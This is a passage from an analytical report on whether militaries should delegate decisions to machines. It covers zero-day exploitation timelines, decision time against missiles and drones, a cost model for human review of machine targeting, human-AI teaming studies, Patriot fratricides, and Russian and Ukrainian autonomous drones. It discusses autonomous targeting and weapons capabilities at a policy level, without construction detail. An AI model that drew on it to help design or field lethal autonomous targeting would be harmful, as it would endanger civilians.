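Another popular measure is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack. The Cipher Brief's contributor relies on the Zero Day Clock, an online tracker that security researchers maintain, for the claim that the average fell below a week and then below a day in 2026, and could reach one minute by 2028. The method and yearly figures are in Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide*:

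| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median days to first attack | Mean days | Attacked on or before day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 68% |

In this version, the mean has fallen below a week but not below a day. An independent check covered this version in May 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 44 flaws. Zero Day Clock explains that the forecasts extend an exponential curve. Attacks may not follow that curve.

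The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The tracker includes only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5 per cent of those made public. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody was systematically tracking such attacks in 2018, and that the public catalogue of flaws doesn't record when each one actually became known. Jericho works on a competing commercial database, but the two counts differ widely. For 2024, that database had 89 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before disclosure), while the tracker had 320. Google's researchers also found a steep fall, but from an average of only 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

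Recent years also look faster than they are because later attacks can't be counted yet. This bias can make an average negative if most of the attacks counted so far came before disclosure and the slow ones are still to come. StackHawk (2026), a security company, admits the bias but claims it can't have that effect.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes breaches that Google's Mandiant unit investigated. It puts the average time from the release of a fix to the first attack on the flaw at about minus seven days in 2025, which means that attackers routinely used flaws before a fix existed. This supports delegation less than it seems to, because a machine with permission to install fixes would have had nothing to install in those cases. Delegation would help only if the defenders' software could also find the flaw and write the fix before the attackers got in.

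Mandiant's other figures suggest that defenders lose most of their time before anyone has a decision to make. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, so saving two minutes on the response would hardly matter. But Kutscher's figure for handoffs between criminal groups fits the objection better. One group often breaks into a network and passes it on to another, and the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No security team can meet, discuss and respond in 22 seconds. The attackers saved this time by preparing, since the first group increasingly installs what the second will need. Kutscher recommends that defenders prepare too, by treating minor alerts as urgent.

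Defenders could also let software disconnect a suspicious computer at once and leave a person to decide whether to reconnect it. In a false alarm, someone would usually lose an hour's work. The Cipher Brief's contributor likewise separates actions that people can reverse from those they can't.

### Drones and planned strikes

A drone flying at 30 metres a second that loses its radio link 300 metres from its target has ten seconds left to fly. If the pilot has already chosen the target, software only has to hold the course. Ten seconds would be long enough for a pilot with a working link to see a child in the road and turn the drone away, but jamming, which is common in Ukraine, takes away that chance. If the drone then picks its own target, it does so mainly because the link was lost, rather than because the pilot was too slow to decide.

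The people under attack have the same ten seconds or fewer to detect the drone, identify it and shoot. A soldier might manage that against one drone, but if twenty arrive together, the case for an automatic gun is about as strong as it is on a ship.

Planned strikes leave the most time for a person to decide. In *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Ved Shinde writes that the American military's Maven targeting software speeds up targeting decisions tenfold without sacrificing judgement. He gives no measurements of either the speed or the quality of judgement. Suppose a staff used to spend nine and a half hours preparing a strike and half an hour reviewing it. If software cuts the preparation to 57 minutes and the review still takes half an hour, the review's share of the total rises from 5 per cent to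 about a third, and commanders will start to notice it.

Whether the half-hour does any harm depends on the target. A bridge will still be there in the afternoon, so a careful review does no harm. A mobile missile launcher may drive away after 20 minutes, in which case even a five-minute review uses up a quarter of the time available to strike it.

### Whether faster is better

The argument about time also assumes that the faster side gains an advantage. It borrows Boyd's decision cycle, but his work gives little support to the case for speed alone. Murray and colleagues credit him with showing that adaptive orientation matters as well as tempo, meaning that a force must keep revising its picture of the situation as things change. They extend this to efforts to influence what people believe, where opinion may have shifted by the time a headquarters acts. Their essay is a theoretical proposal,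 and they don't test it.

Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who worked on Maven. In the 2024 paper *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, he expects AI to be most effective when it helps people observe and orient before they decide. He calls faster command "often critical", but he wants an advantage over the enemy, which a force can also get by disrupting the enemy's communications and decisions. In the near term he expects AI to help more with planning than with operations, and in planning a delay of a few minutes for human thought seldom matters.

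Some capable attackers choose to move slowly. In Mandiant's espionage cases, the median intruder stayed hidden for 122 days. A spy who wants to read a government's messages for months gains nothing by finishing in an hour, and moving quickly might set off an alarm.

Governments can benefit from waiting too. Shinde retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that fire automatically at any Soviet ship crossing the line. Such weapons might have deterred the Soviet Union, but the captains could no longer have chosen to hold fire while the two governments talked, and a few hours' delay could have been more useful than firing quickly. Shinde's own argument against speed is that people can see a crisis from the opponent's side and step back from it.

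Andy Owen, a former British intelligence officer, goes further in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*. He wants to slow down technological progress itself, because nobody can yet predict the dangers that new technologies bring. This may be a good reason for governments to develop weapons more slowly, but it doesn't help a captain whose opponent already has a fast missile.

The table below applies the time budget to each task. The times for missiles, drones and strikes come from the worked examples above.

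| Task | Time available | What limits the response | Is a person too slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, from the horizon | 106 seconds, of which about 50 for the decision | How well the crew has prepared | Usually not |
| Missile at 900 m/s, from the horizon | 35 seconds, of which about 2 to 13 for the decision | Radar range and interceptor speed | Often |
| Missile at 300 m/s, last nautical mile | 6 seconds | The missile's speed | Yes, unless someone has approved firing in advance |
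| Stopping a network intruder | Hours in AISI's test, but 22 seconds between some criminal groups | Noticing the intruder, and the number of attacks | Sometimes, mainly for the first containment step |
| Fixing a software flaw | Anything from years to less than nothing | Whether a fix exists | Sometimes, once there is a fix to install |
| Attacking with a drone, last 300 metres | 10 seconds | The radio link | No, if the link works |
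| Defending against drones at 300 metres | 10 seconds or less | Detection, and the number of drones | Often, against a group |
| Planned strike on a bridge | Hours or days | Preparation | No |
| Strike on a mobile launcher | About 20 minutes | How long the launcher stays | Not yet, but the pressure grows as other steps get faster |

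## Does the human make the team better than the machine alone?

An officer who has twenty minutes before a mobile launcher drives away has time to check the target, but the check is worth making only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. If human checks don't do that, removing people makes a force better as well as faster, so it would have a reason to remove them even without a rival.

### When a check is worth the delay

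A person who reviews a machine's targets can prevent a wrongful engagement, which is an attack on something friendly or harmless. The delay can cause a missed engagement, in which a real threat gets through. Suppose review prevents a wrongful engagement in a share *a* of all cases and causes a missed one in a share *b*. If a wrongful engagement costs W and a missed one costs M, review pays when:

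a × W > b × M, or equivalently W ÷ M > b ÷ a

If *a* is 2 per cent and *b* is 1 per cent, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer saves 20 friendly or harmless targets and lets 10 threats through. At these rates, review is worthwhile if a wrongful engagement is more than half as harmful as a missed threat.

The risks of waiting and of firing by mistake depend on where the force is and what is happening around it. In peacetime, a frigate near a busy air route could kill hundreds of passengers by mistake and perhaps start a war, so its captain should accept considerable delay before firing. During a war, when civilian flights have been cancelled, the same captain could lose the ship by waiting and would have few harmless aircraft to hit by mistake.

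Review also prevents fewer errors as machines improve. If the machine would wrongly attack in 4 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches half of these, review prevents wrongful attacks in 2 per cent of cases. If a better machine errs in only 1 per cent, the same reviewer prevents them in 0.5 per cent, and review is worthwhile only if a wrongful engagement does more than twice as much harm as a missed one. A faster opponent raises *b*, which also makes review harder to justify. Reviewers also make mistakes, such as refusing a shot they should have allowed, and these belong in *b* with the losses from delay.

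A reviewer can be useful without being better than the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse several rules for combining a person's judgement with a machine's. Under one rule, the team accepts a positive finding only if both agree, which is roughly how a crew with a person in the loop decides to fire. They expect this rule to work best when true positives are rare, because it cuts false alarms.

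The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented radar contacts. The machine recognises 95 per cent of hostile contacts and mistakes 5 per cent of harmless ones for hostile. The person recognises 90 per cent of hostile contacts and mistakes 10 per cent of harmless ones. Each judges without seeing the other's answer, and their errors are independent.

| | 100 hostile, 900 harmless | 900 hostile, 100 harmless |
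|---|---|---|
| Machine alone: threats missed | 5 | 45 |
| Machine alone: wrongful engagements | 45 | 5 |
| Both must agree: threats missed | 14.5 | 130.5 |
| Both must agree: wrongful engagements | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Review pays if a wrongful engagement costs more than | 0.23 missed ones | 19 missed ones |

In a sky full of airliners, the weaker judge prevents about 40 wrongful engagements and misses about 10 extra threats. In a massed attack, the same person prevents fewer than five wrongful engagements and misses 85 extra threats, not counting any losses from delay. A commander might therefore want the person's approval on most days but not during the attack. This reason for variable autonomy doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

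The benefit of adding a person depends on the person and the machine making different mistakes. A person who tends to be fooled by the same contacts, or who accepts whatever the machine proposes, adds little. Campagner and colleagues prove that a team can beat both partners only if at least one of them identifies and corrects the other's errors. In seven clinical datasets, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine makes people less likely to correct it. Even when people leaned towards the machine, some teams still beat both partners, as long as the two tended to be wrong about different cases.

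### What happened to the chess teams

The chess tournament that the UK Ministry of Defence used as evidence for human-machine teaming took place online in June 2005. It was a freestyle event, so players could use any computers they liked. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

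Hydra, a chess machine with special hardware, entered the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament in versions with 16 and 32 processors. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Amateurs won the tournament. Four days earlier, with four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) had concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest player on the planet.

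Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because their programs agreed on them, and split up the analysis. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared different programs' evaluations of it. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. In the deciding game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they rejected a move that almost every program ranked first in favor of one that would force his queen out of place.

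They had also done much of the work beforehand. Stephen had played hundreds of computer games with the opening they used against Dobrov, and after 16 moves they had gained two minutes on the clock. But they said their main weakness was extremely complex positions, which they often couldn't solve in the time allowed. Each side in the Dobrov game had an hour, plus 15 seconds a move, which is far more time than any captain has to respond to a missile.

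The computers then improved. A team using Hydra's hardware won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in a qualifying stage with 112 participants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But it came sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that the winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written the chess program Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings. People could still add something in 2007, though Rajlich's experience of writing one of the best programs probably helped.

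Correspondence chess gives people a much better chance to contribute, since they have days for each move and may use any program. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, reports that they now add little. Jon Edwards had just become the 32nd world correspondence champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. The fifth champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with 12 more wins than losses. As late as 2017, Edwards beat the Russian champion with a prepared move that programs rejected unless they searched deeply. Neural-network programs have since closed most such gaps, and he writes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

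Edwards thinks people may still be able to exploit small advantages through very long manoeuvres that programs can't calculate to the end. He tried this in the world final and spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn, but the game ended in a draw.

Better play produces more draws in chess, so the draws do not prove that people have become useless. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games did. When both sides play almost without error, a person who understands the position slightly better cannot turn that advantage into a win. Still, a correspondence player who let a program choose every move today would probably do almost as well.

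The main text of the UK Ministry of Defence's 2018 note on teaming relies on the 2005 result, although a footnote records that DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached the very highest level in four hours by playing against itself. Military research was still using the example in 2021. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review with authors from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, calls it a classic case of novices with a program outplaying masters, but doesn't mention that the masters had programs too. The result was better evidence for the value of a good method of using computers than for an advantage of people over machines.

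Chess lacks several features of war that could make people more useful. Both players see the whole board, neither can disguise a piece, and the rules don't change during the game. AlphaZero could practise the exact game it would play as many times as needed, whereas an air force can only guess what the next war will look like. So people may keep their advantage longer in war than they did in chess, if they have time to use it.

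### What experiments on teams have found

Much evidence comes from outside chess and war. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. This produced 370 effect sizes in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

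On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

Two experiments in the pool, by Cabrera and colleagues, used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and people and AI together reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55 per cent of the time, and together they reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

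The person's help seems to disappear just when the machine overtakes them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person in the loop as machines improve. The experiments are close to that arrangement, since in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Approving a target is a choice between set options, and teams did worse on tasks of that kind (−0.27) than on tasks such as writing or drawing (+0.19, though that gain could be chance).

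Dividing the work might help more than reviewing it. The three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance showed an average gain of 0.22, but with so few results, that could easily be chance.

These findings may also be out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of the systems were simple classifiers built before today's leading language models. In an October 2026 paper in *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Almost none of these papers were in their earlier pool. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35.

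Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, so about nine-tenths of them can't be used to judge whether adding a person improved on the machine. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the new analysis, and its human authors checked just 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. But its results match those of an earlier analysis of mostly different studies, which makes the basic pattern hard to dismiss.

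The newer analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. If the result holds up, it supports the ministry's advice to design teams around what each partner does best, and counts against using officers mainly to approve decisions software has already made.

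Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) interpreted the 2024 results more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Human–AI teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback (0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

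The contrast was sharper when the AI also gave explanations. The result was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly if people can find out whether to believe them. Their evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments gave feedback to some people and not others.

A radar operator has years of training that an online volunteer lacks, so military teams could do better than those in the average experiment. But operators get poor feedback in war. An operator who refuses to fire may never learn what the contact was, and after a missile hits, there may be little left to identify. Most of the feedback has to come from exercises, where the staff know what every contact was.

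Medicine is a fairer comparison than hotel reviews because clinicians are experts and their mistakes can kill. *From Tool to Teammate* tested 70 clinicians on difficult diagnoses. The clinicians and a specially adapted language model each gave an opinion, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 75 per cent with ordinary reference tools and 82 or 85 per cent with the model, depending on whether the clinician or the model went first. The model alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the teams could be due to chance.

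An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues gave worse results. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

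Other medical evidence favours combining people and machines. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* combined diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups made up of only one or the other. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers collect human and machine judgements independently and combine them statistically. People can evidently contribute useful knowledge even when they are bad at deciding whether to follow a machine's advice.

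A headquarters could use this by having an officer judge each target before seeing the software's assessment. A fixed rule would then combine the two judgments. This would keep the officer's errors separate from the software's, but it would take time, and under most such rules the officer would lose the final say. A government that keeps people in the decision so that somebody is responsible for it might find that hard to accept.

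*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies of AI in hospitals, found that most reported benefits from human-AI teams. But the studies define effectiveness inconsistently and rarely track what happens to patients. Experiments that only count correct answers would also mislead a military, because they treat every error as equally bad. In the massed attack in the table above, the team makes more than twice as many mistakes as the machine, but a commander should still prefer the team if one wrongful engagement is worse than 19 missed ones.

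### What the air trials compared

Military trials would be better evidence if they compared human-machine teams with machines alone. The UK Ministry of Defence based its claim that software could beat American fighter pilots on a 2016 paper about ALPHA, a program that flew simulated fighters. Its best-known opponent, the retired US Air Force colonel Gene Lee, couldn't score a kill against it, and it shot him down whenever the fight went on for long. Lee fought against ALPHA, so the result doesn't show how a person would perform working with it.

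DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a similar contest in August 2020, the AlphaDogfight Trials. A program by Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights with guns. The program had the exact position of the pilot's aircraft, which no real sensor would provide. It also took head-on shots that air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision. A person might have added little in that contest, because no one had to identify targets or decide whether to spare anyone.

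DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to real aircraft. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A to protect the aircraft but didn't have to take over. DARPA presented this mainly as proof that such software could fly safely and obey the rules for training flights, and it didn't publish who won. The trial didn't measure whether a pilot and the software together would have fought better than the software alone.

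The US Air Force's 2025 DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments came closer to testing a team. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control centre, worked out how to respond to a series of problems, with or without software that suggested options. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working without it.

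More options are useful only if they would work. An American general involved in the programme said in September 2025 that some of the software's early plans would not have worked. In a later experiment, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of the best software's solutions were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those people produced unaided, and that people took about 19 minutes. If those figures are accurate, the software is now better than people at writing the plans, and the battle manager contributes mainly by choosing between them.

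DASH compared people who had software with people who didn't. That is a sensible way to decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't test the software working alone. The Air Force could test that by using the software's first choice in some runs, letting an officer choose in others, and counting the friendly aircraft lost and the enemies missed in each.

### Why the Patriot crews didn't catch the errors

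The best-known errors in real air defence happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew. Its computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. On 2 April, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

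In the Tornado case, the British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself had probably failed. The battery was also working without its normal communications, so its crew couldn't easily ask anyone else what the contact was. But they could have waited, and the board thought that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

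A minute's hesitation can help the team by letting more information arrive, even if the person contributes nothing else. But a real anti-radiation missile might have destroyed the battery's radar and perhaps killed its crew during the same delay. The crew had trained to fire early and to trust the system.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, analysed what had gone wrong. He argued that the Army had automated much of the work without thinking enough about what remained for people to do. Watching a mostly reliable machine for hours is hard, and the crews' routine drills hadn't prepared them to notice when it was wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes an American general, Michael Vane, who described the result as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

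Hawley thought that more automation called for operators with more expertise, whereas armies often hope it will let them get by with fewer people or less training. If Hawley is right, the break-even leaves out the time it takes to develop that expertise. An army that wants its crews to catch half of a machine's errors may have to spend years training them.

The UK Ministry of Defence took the Patriot incidents as evidence that people help guard against catastrophic error if a force integrates them well. The incidents show only what happens when a force integrates them badly. They also do not show that the machine would have done better alone, because it made the original mistake and would presumably have fired anyway. In terms of the break-even, the crews prevented no wrongful engagements in these cases, so any time they took was wasted. Better-trained crews would plausibly have caught the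 errors, but this is hard to prove from a handful of incidents.

### How far the narrow-AI assumption still holds

The ministry's 2018 argument for human-machine teams applied only to narrow AI. The ministry expected people to stay better than machines at understanding context "for a long time".

Language models are the main reason to doubt that the limit to narrow AI still fits in late 2026. OpenAI built GPT-4 for general use, yet in the trial by Goh and colleagues it outscored physicians on open-ended diagnosis. For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues drew on earlier reviews of generative AI in education, software engineering, creative work and medicine. General-purpose models now do at least some of the work in all of these fields.

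The assumption about context has weakened less evenly across tasks. Where Vaccaro and colleagues had results for AI alone, AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creative ones. But researchers choose tasks they can score, and they usually give participants all the relevant information. Diagnosing from a written case is much easier to test than judging whether a crowd outside a checkpoint is angry or frightened.

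Close combat is probably where the 2018 view holds up best. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. He thinks they can't replace a soldier's judgement in a street, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He acknowledges that people also make mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio messages all pointed to the same place. He authorised his Rangers to fire on it, and two Americans were wounded.

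Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between reports might have prevented his mistake, but he would not let it make the decision. He also argues that more data and computing power won't solve the problem, because machines compute rather than judge. His experience is good evidence of how confusing such fighting is, but not of what every future machine will be unable to do. To find out, someone would have to test machines and soldiers on the same confused scenes, including some in which all the reports agree but are wrong.

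A planner in 2026 can judge task by task whether the ministry's assumptions still hold. The ministry's reasons for expecting people to add something are still fairly strong for an infantry assault inside a town. They are much weaker for a headquarters job that consists of reading reports, comparing options and recommending one. For that job, the planner should ask for a trial of an officer working with the software against the software alone before assuming that the officer improves the result.

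## Are rivals in fact readier to delegate?

A force that keeps people in its decisions falls behind only if its opponents take people out of theirs. The best evidence on whether they will is what their machines have already done in war, which analysts can learn from wreckage, video and the people who used the machines. Stated policy is weaker evidence, because a government can ignore its policy or word it so loosely that it rules out very little. Inferences from what a country could build, or from what its officers predict in journals, are weaker still, because the country may never use such weapons and the officers don't speak for their government. There is now evidence of use from Russia and Ukraine, but almost all the evidence on China is policy or inference.

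### What Russian drones decide

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed three people. The New York Times investigated the attack. El País (Uruguay)'s *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* reports that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, but that it chose its exact target there by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building and never reached them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

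Most of the evidence comes from wreckage. The drones had no antennas for remote control, although Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone proves little, since a drone without a radio could be flying a preset route. But the Russians had not encrypted the onboard computer, so investigators could read its memory, where they found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the American chip company Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainians did most of the examination and have an interest in the result, and Bondar made her judgement conditional on their findings being right.

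"Fully autonomous" overstates how much was left to the drone. A person picked the petrol station, and that choice put civilians in danger. Software picked a spot within it. That is close to pre-authorisation, with tight limits on the place and the type of target. But without a radio nobody could call the drone off, so people were out of the loop from launch onwards. The three people died because the drone flew badly, and a pilot with a working link might have steered round the building.

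It is unclear how often Russia does this. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported a claim by "Flash", a Ukrainian radio specialist, that Russia had begun mass use of an autonomous version of this drone, the Molniya, around the city. The New York Times investigation described the system as experimental. Tom's Hardware dates the Molniya's first AI-guided test flights to May 2026, after months of similar trials with another drone, the V2U.

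Ukrainian investigators have also found the Jetson Orin in an upgraded Shahed attack drone, a cruise missile and the V2U. Finding the computer is weaker evidence than finding the targeting code, because the same computer can be used just to navigate. The V2U navigates by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia wanted this method because Ukraine is good at disrupting satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

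Russia's diplomats have kept the option of such weapons open. They have long argued in Geneva that the existing laws of war are enough, and in November 2025 Russia voted in a UN General Assembly committee against a resolution calling for urgent work towards binding rules. The vote did not divide Britain's adversaries from its allies. The United States also voted against the resolution, China abstained and 156 states voted in favour, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

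### Why jamming moves control onto the drone

Jamming explains why anyone would build an attack drone with no radio. The pilot of an ordinary first-person-view drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio all the way to impact. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the pilot's signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. They use larger jammers to cover wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones.

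Terminal guidance software steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight, typically 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The pilot flies until the target is in view, confirms it and hands over the steering. The software then finds the target again in each new image and corrects the drone's course towards it. One of the most widely used systems, the VGI-9, can follow a vehicle moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission to enable targeting, then identifies the target in an enlarged inset of the video. The screen also shows how bad the interference is.

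VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka in which the crew confirmed the target and the drone steered itself through the final dive. A scout drone had picked up signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost them to jamming. A third, known as Lipa, then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the target by checking the camera image against a digital map, and Lipa locked on and switched control to the drone. The Bumblebee dived, lost contact with the crew near the ground and hit the outer wall. It isn't clear whether anyone was hurt.

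Lipa and his navigator chose the target and the moment of attack, but gave up the chance to change their minds in the last few seconds. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second locks on from a kilometre away and loses its link ten seconds from impact, the pilot has about 23 seconds to call off the attack, if the system allows it. An ordinary drone that lost its link at the same point would probably crash, so the pilot of a guided drone has to be surer of the target before locking on.

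Speed matters here too, but the radio causes more of the delay than the pilot's thinking does. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot is reacting to a position the vehicle has already left.

The boundary between steering and choosing a target is not always clear. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). He said that if he sets a point two or three kilometres from a car on the approach, the system adjusts to the car by itself. Another system, ZIR, detects infantry, tanks and civilian cars without help. Its maker wants drones that can search a set area and attack what they find without any link to a person. Much of the technology for that is already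 on board, so the main change may be in what the drone is allowed to do.

CSIS reports that attacks succeed around 10 to 20 per cent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten drones per hit under manual control and fewer than two with autonomous navigation. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems, not from a controlled trial. A hit means landing within a reasonable distance of the target, so a drone may strike a tank without destroying it.

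The hit rate without AI is also uncertain. In 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official predicted about 80 per cent with AI. That would roughly double the success rate of pilots who start at 40 per cent and raise it about fivefold for those who start at 15 per cent. In either case, people had already confirmed the targets, so the figures are good evidence for letting software steer but don't show whether it would choose targets well.

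### Too few soldiers

Ukraine's second reason to delegate is a shortage of soldiers, which would remain even if jamming stopped. On taking office, its then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation, according to an article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief. Front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and some have as few as 30 per cent. Russia also targets drone pilots. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a single week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit.

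Remote control helps keep soldiers alive without delegating anything. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian positions for 45 days while their operators stayed somewhere safe. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that drones and robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. People steered the robots in a similar operation in December 2024, but reports of "unmanned" attacks often fail to distinguish remote control from autonomy.

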